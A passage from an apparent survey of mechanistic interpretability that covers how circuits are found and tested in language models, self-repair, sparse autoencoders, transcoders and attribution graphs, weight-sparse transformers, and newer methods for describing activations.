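The circuit for sequences did worse than the baseline on indirect objects, but the mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 27% appeared in both single-task circuits, 39% only in the one for indirect objects, 32% only in the one for sequences, and 2% in neither. The search had evidently combined parts of two circuits rather than finding a new mechanism for both tasks.

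Rai and colleagues conclude that someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could not tell that it covers two tasks "whose own circuits are mutually useless". "Mutually useless" is a little strong for a score of 0.24, but they are right that high faithfulness does not imply a single mechanism. The pattern also appeared when they measured the effect of each connection directly instead of estimating it from gradients. With a cruder form of attribution patching, however, it did not appear in two of nine pairs of tasks in larger models. In one of those pairs, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on the other task.

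### Do circuits hold when the prompts change?

A model can also use different mechanisms for different prompts within a single task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing details such as the order of the names, the number of people or the wording of a sum. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related ones, in 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. All nine pairs for sequence completion worked in both directions, but none of the seven pairs for indirect objects in GPT-2 did.

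To decide when a circuit had failed, they estimated how much its faithfulness score would vary by chance. They drew two random samples, with replacement, from the 200 test prompts and compared the circuit's scores on them. After 2,000 repetitions, they took the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor. A circuit failed on a new variant if it scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than the noise floor.

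The median noise floor was 5.6 percentage points, so some of the failures may be small, but others were large. When Qwen2.5-7B had to recall which object was in a given box, the circuit for the first box in the list scored 0.93 on questions about that box but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The test measures the variation from choosing different test prompts, but not from repeating the search on new prompts of the same kind. A second search might find a somewhat different circuit, which could explain some of the smaller shortfalls.

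One response is to sort the prompts before searching for circuits. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which connections had high attribution scores, then found a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit had worked on the other variant, this grouping mostly separated the two variants, and in four of the seven the new circuits clearly covered different variants. Circuits found from random groups of the same prompts did so in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the sorted groups were not consistently better than random ones.

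Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, search for circuits without contrasting prompts. They compute gradients for several paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions that the paraphrases share, on the assumption that differences in wording mostly affect other directions. In GPT-2, the ten heads this method ranked highest for indirect objects all belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. But Zhang and colleagues still test their circuits by inserting corrupted activations, so their faithfulness scores depend on the choice of contrast.

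### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Wang and colleagues' 13-head and 26-head circuits show that more than one circuit can be faithful. The larger circuit contains the smaller one, but Rai and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two circuits work in the same way. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that worked on each other's prompts, and 0.55 for pairs in which only one circuit worked on the other's prompts.

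Tang and colleagues traced two circuits in Meta's CodeLlama 13B, one for objects in the initial list of boxes and another for objects that a later sentence adds. The early heads that link an object to its box were mostly different in the two circuits, but both circuits still worked well when the researchers swapped these heads between them. Different heads can therefore do the same job, so the same explanation can apply to circuits with different heads.

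### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate a head's role, as it did when backup heads took over from the name movers. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the right token's logit, and ablation replaces its output with one that adds nothing. Without compensation, the logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the ablation shows less than half of the head's direct contribution.

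Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of the language model Pythia-1B separately on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads showed self-repair, especially in later layers, and the same was true in other model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. A researcher therefore cannot correct an ablation result by a fixed percentage.

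Possibly 30% of the repair comes from layer normalisation alone. Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector shorter, so the model divides it by a smaller number and everything else in it grows. If S is the scaling factor before the ablation and S′ the one after it, and no other component reacts, then

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

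If the original logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% rescaling is therefore enough to produce almost all the self-repair in the example. The logit difference is less sensitive to rescaling, because the same 2% adds only 0.07 to a difference of 3.5.

The rest comes from later heads and MLPs. When the name movers are removed, the two negative name movers can compensate by lowering the names' logits less. *Copy Suppression*, a 2023 study of one attention head, attributes 39% of the self-repair to these two heads. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that attention layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout. Dropout, the cause Wang and colleagues suspected, therefore cannot be the only one.

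A small effect from ablating one head is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because later components may compensate for the loss. Comparing the ablation's effect with the head's direct effect on the output can reveal this compensation.

### Benchmarks and toolkits

Benchmarks fix the tasks and the scoring so that researchers can compare search methods. MIB, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025), separately tests methods that locate circuits and methods that locate single variables within activations. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers cannot extend MIB to their own data. A high rank on a benchmark shows that a method works well for the included tasks and the chosen ablation, but a circuit for a new behaviour still needs its own tests.

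Toolkits make it easier to run those tests. Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a library that ablates connections quickly and lets users choose whether to replace activations with zeros, means or activations from other prompts. Seth and colleagues' CircuitKIT includes 13 search methods, six of which they have tested on several model families. It can build contrasting prompts from a user's own examples, and it reports six diagnostics instead of one faithfulness score, because a different ablation can reverse the ranking of two search methods. Researchers can use these diagnostics to see whether a result depends on the method, but they still have to decide which ablation fits their question.

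### What an incomplete circuit can predict

Few circuits would pass every test described here, but an incomplete circuit can still be useful if it lets researchers predict correctly what the model will do on new prompts or after new interventions. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict, correctly, that GPT-2 would make more errors when a sentence repeats the right name, though they concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the repeated right name, which Wang and colleagues' account had not covered, so a prediction can be correct even when the explanation behind it is incomplete.

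Tang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a study of how CodeLlama 13B handles sentences such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". A probe could detect the removal at both the word "jar" and the box number. Projecting out the probe's directions at "jar" brought the jar back into the model's answers, but projecting them out at the box number did not. The model therefore seems to mark the object as removed without regard to the box. The researchers could not trace the rest of the mechanism.

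This partial account predicts errors that the original test could not reveal, because that test put each object in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three new situations. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object and how often erasing the mark at the best single layer restored it in those cases.

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B: left out | Restored | Llama 3.1 70B: left out | Restored |
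|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Remove the hat from Box 0", but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and one pill is removed | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The peach is removed, then put in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

Some omissions may be ordinary mistakes, since CodeLlama often names only part of a box's contents. But such mistakes would not explain why erasing the mark usually restored the object in the first two situations. The third prediction held for CodeLlama but failed for the larger model, which left out the peach in only a handful of prompts. To answer correctly there, a model must track which instruction came last, and the proposed mark contains no information about order.

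## How are circuits traced in larger models?

The indirect object circuit consists of whole attention heads, and automated searches usually treat each MLP as one component too. These units are too coarse for large models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that a head or an MLP has many unrelated roles across different texts, so a researcher who learns that it matters for one prompt still knows little about what it contributes. Neurons are much smaller units, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore tried to find better units first and then trace the connections between them.

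### Three features in two dimensions

One likely reason why neurons are hard to interpret is superposition. A model in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks that compress a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then try to recover the list:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

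where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As an invented example, take three features, two dimensions and b = 0. The columns of W are three directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

| Active features | h | Projections onto d₁, d₂, d₃ | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
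| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Any two of the directions interfere, with a dot product of −0.5. When one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference completely. Two active features each lose half their value, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, 95% of the inputs with at least one active feature have exactly one. That share falls to 43% if each is active on half of all inputs.

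The first coordinate of h is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to all three. Many real neurons behave like this, while others in the same layer respond to one clear concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports the same mixture in one of its small networks, but describes it as much less certain that the exact geometry carries over to real models.

### Sparse autoencoders

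If activations are sums of overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder or SAE. In its basic form, it computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂,

and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The list f is usually much longer than the activation h, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one SAE feature. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the sparsity term, rewards using few features and keeping their activations small. The columns of W₂ need a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink f and enlarge W₂ to avoid the penalty.

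The three directions above show why the sparsity term is necessary. They add up to zero, so the activation (1, 0) equals both d₁ and 3d₁ + 2d₂ + 2d₃. The coefficients add up to 1 in the first reconstruction and 7 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first, which is the right one. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at a coefficient of 0.9 instead of 1, because the reduction in the penalty is larger than the reconstruction error it introduces. A later design, the TopK SAE, avoids this by keeping a fixed number of the largest values and setting the rest to zero.

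Training an SAE requires no labels. Researchers or language models name each feature afterwards, based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

### SAE features as probes

If SAEs find the concepts a model represents, a probe on a few SAE features might need less data or generalise better than one on the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with methods that used the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks.

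They tested whether adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods would improve results. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the test scores. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score when data was plentiful and balanced, and it didn't help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

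A feature's label in a circuit diagram can suggest a more general concept than the feature detects. For example, an SAE feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected that phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

The comparison removes one possible argument that SAEs find the right units, namely that their features make better probes, so support for an SAE-based circuit has to come from interventions. SAE features may still be useful for circuits. A plain probe is trained with labels to find the direction that best predicts one chosen property, while an SAE is trained without labels to divide up all the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even a model's true features might improve probes only slightly.

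### Replacing the MLPs

SAE features are also hard to connect across layers because an MLP sits between one layer's features and the next layer's. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical SAE feature combines a large number of neurons, each with its own non-linearity. How strongly one feature affects another therefore depends on the rest of the input.

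A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a wider hidden layer in which few features are active at once. If the attention patterns and layer normalisation stay fixed, only linear steps lie between two transcoder features, so researchers can read the direct connection between them from their weights.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a(k) holds the feature values at layer k, the prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ is

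ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over k ≤ ℓ.

The aim is to represent a feature once, even if several layers build it up together. The training loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test left out the easiest cases.

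### Attribution graphs

A replacement model that often gives different answers is a poor basis for explaining the original, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention patterns and the layer normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original model's run. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

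With these parts fixed, the direct effect of feature s on a later feature t is

edge(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a(s) is the value of s and w(s → t) adds up all the linear paths between them. The edges into t add up to the input of its activation function. An attribution graph contains these edges for one prompt, together with the tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. What remains is often still hundreds of nodes, which researchers sort by hand into groups with similar meanings.

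### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could find the answer in two steps, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

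The graph contains two routes to "Austin". In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas and capital features lead to "Austin". The second route is a shortcut that doesn't involve Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph in the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, a stronger change than ablation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

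In a more specific test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Like the board edits in Othello-GPT, this test is good evidence that the model can use the edited representation, in this case to choose the capital. It doesn't measure how much of the original answer came from the shortcut. Replacing Texas with places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

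The graph is incomplete in two ways. Error nodes have no interpretation and no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph includes the heads' OV circuits but not their QK circuits. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases, each of which covers only a small part of the mechanism.

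### Are cross-layer transcoders rewarded for skipping steps?

The February 2026 blog post *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that these transcoders tend to leave out intermediate steps. A circuit is unfaithful in this sense if it omits steps the model performs, even if it reproduces the model's output perfectly.

The researchers built a network with two MLP layers that computes

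(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs and the second combines them. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without a single active feature in the second. Eight features in the first layer served as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A circuit based on this transcoder would show one step where the network takes two. An ordinary transcoder, trained separately for each layer, found both.

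The sparsity penalty causes this because it increases only slightly when an active feature writes to more layers. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together, so four vectors of length 1 count as √4 = 2, while four separate features with one such vector each would count as 4. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving later computation into early features.

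In language models the evidence is less direct. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had roughly even numbers across layers. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a memorised phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer version included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were also active on 11 of 20 newly written lists and on none of 20 control texts. Steering with these features changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer version had no equivalent features and suggested pure memorisation. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit here, so the per-layer version could be misleading instead.

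One reader replied that a missing step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the small network on values other than true and false. The researchers welcomed the idea but argued that two different procedures, such as two ways of multiplying, can give the same output for every input. Another reader had tried one of the post's proposed remedies, a separate penalty for each layer's output vector, and had seen little change in how features were distributed across layers.

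This bias can't explain why Texas appeared in the Dallas graph, because it removes intermediate steps and doesn't add them. But it could exaggerate the shortcut. If an intermediate step is missing from such a graph, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't take it.

### Training a model to have readable circuits

A different approach is to train a model whose own weights are easy to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had few connections.

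They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing each activation outside it with that activation's average. At the same loss, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary (dense) models. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

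1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for any opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last position attends to the opening quote.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, which determines the closing quote.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares this average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. A nested list with 2 opening brackets among 8 tokens averages 0.25, but one with 2 among 40 averages only 0.05, so the circuit treats it as a flat list and predicts only one closing bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made the same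 mistake, which suggests they may use a similar method.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect the method will never be efficient enough for the most capable models. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

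Gao and colleagues also tried to apply the approach to existing models. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They call these results preliminary.

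### Which features change the answer?

Features with similar labels can have different effects. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic researchers describe two transcoder features that are both active on the word "green" in similar contexts. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature connects mainly to later features for colour codes. When they asked for the code for green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

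To test whether such connections help in general, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked which feature in each group would change a given answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking gives 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature most, Claude scored 0.457. Adding the later features that each feature connects to improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the tokens it directly promotes improved it to 0.355. Labels based on activating texts were almost useless for this task, and connections helped only modestly.

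### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into a paragraph of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance.

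To test whether a description reflects something the model uses, researchers edit the description and steer the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited versions. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". Changing the rabbit to a mouse in the description made the model end the poem with "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time.

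The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Claims about general themes and claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable. The network that writes the descriptions may also infer things that the original model did not compute, as a powerful probe can.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works poorly in early layers because it relies on every layer using the same directions as the final one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, corrects for this with the Jacobian lens, which uses a matrix J for each layer. J describes how a small change at that layer affects the final residual stream at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. The lens multiplies an activation by J, then applies the usual normalisation and unembedding. The result is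 a ranked list of words the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the lens's direction for "spider" with its direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens has no direction for concepts that take more than one token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

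The researchers also compared the lens with difference-of-means probes for the unspoken step. They split each probe's direction into a part built from up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically explained 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping only the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping only the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they also held the lens part at its original value throughout the run. Most of each probe's direction therefore had little effect on the answer by itself.
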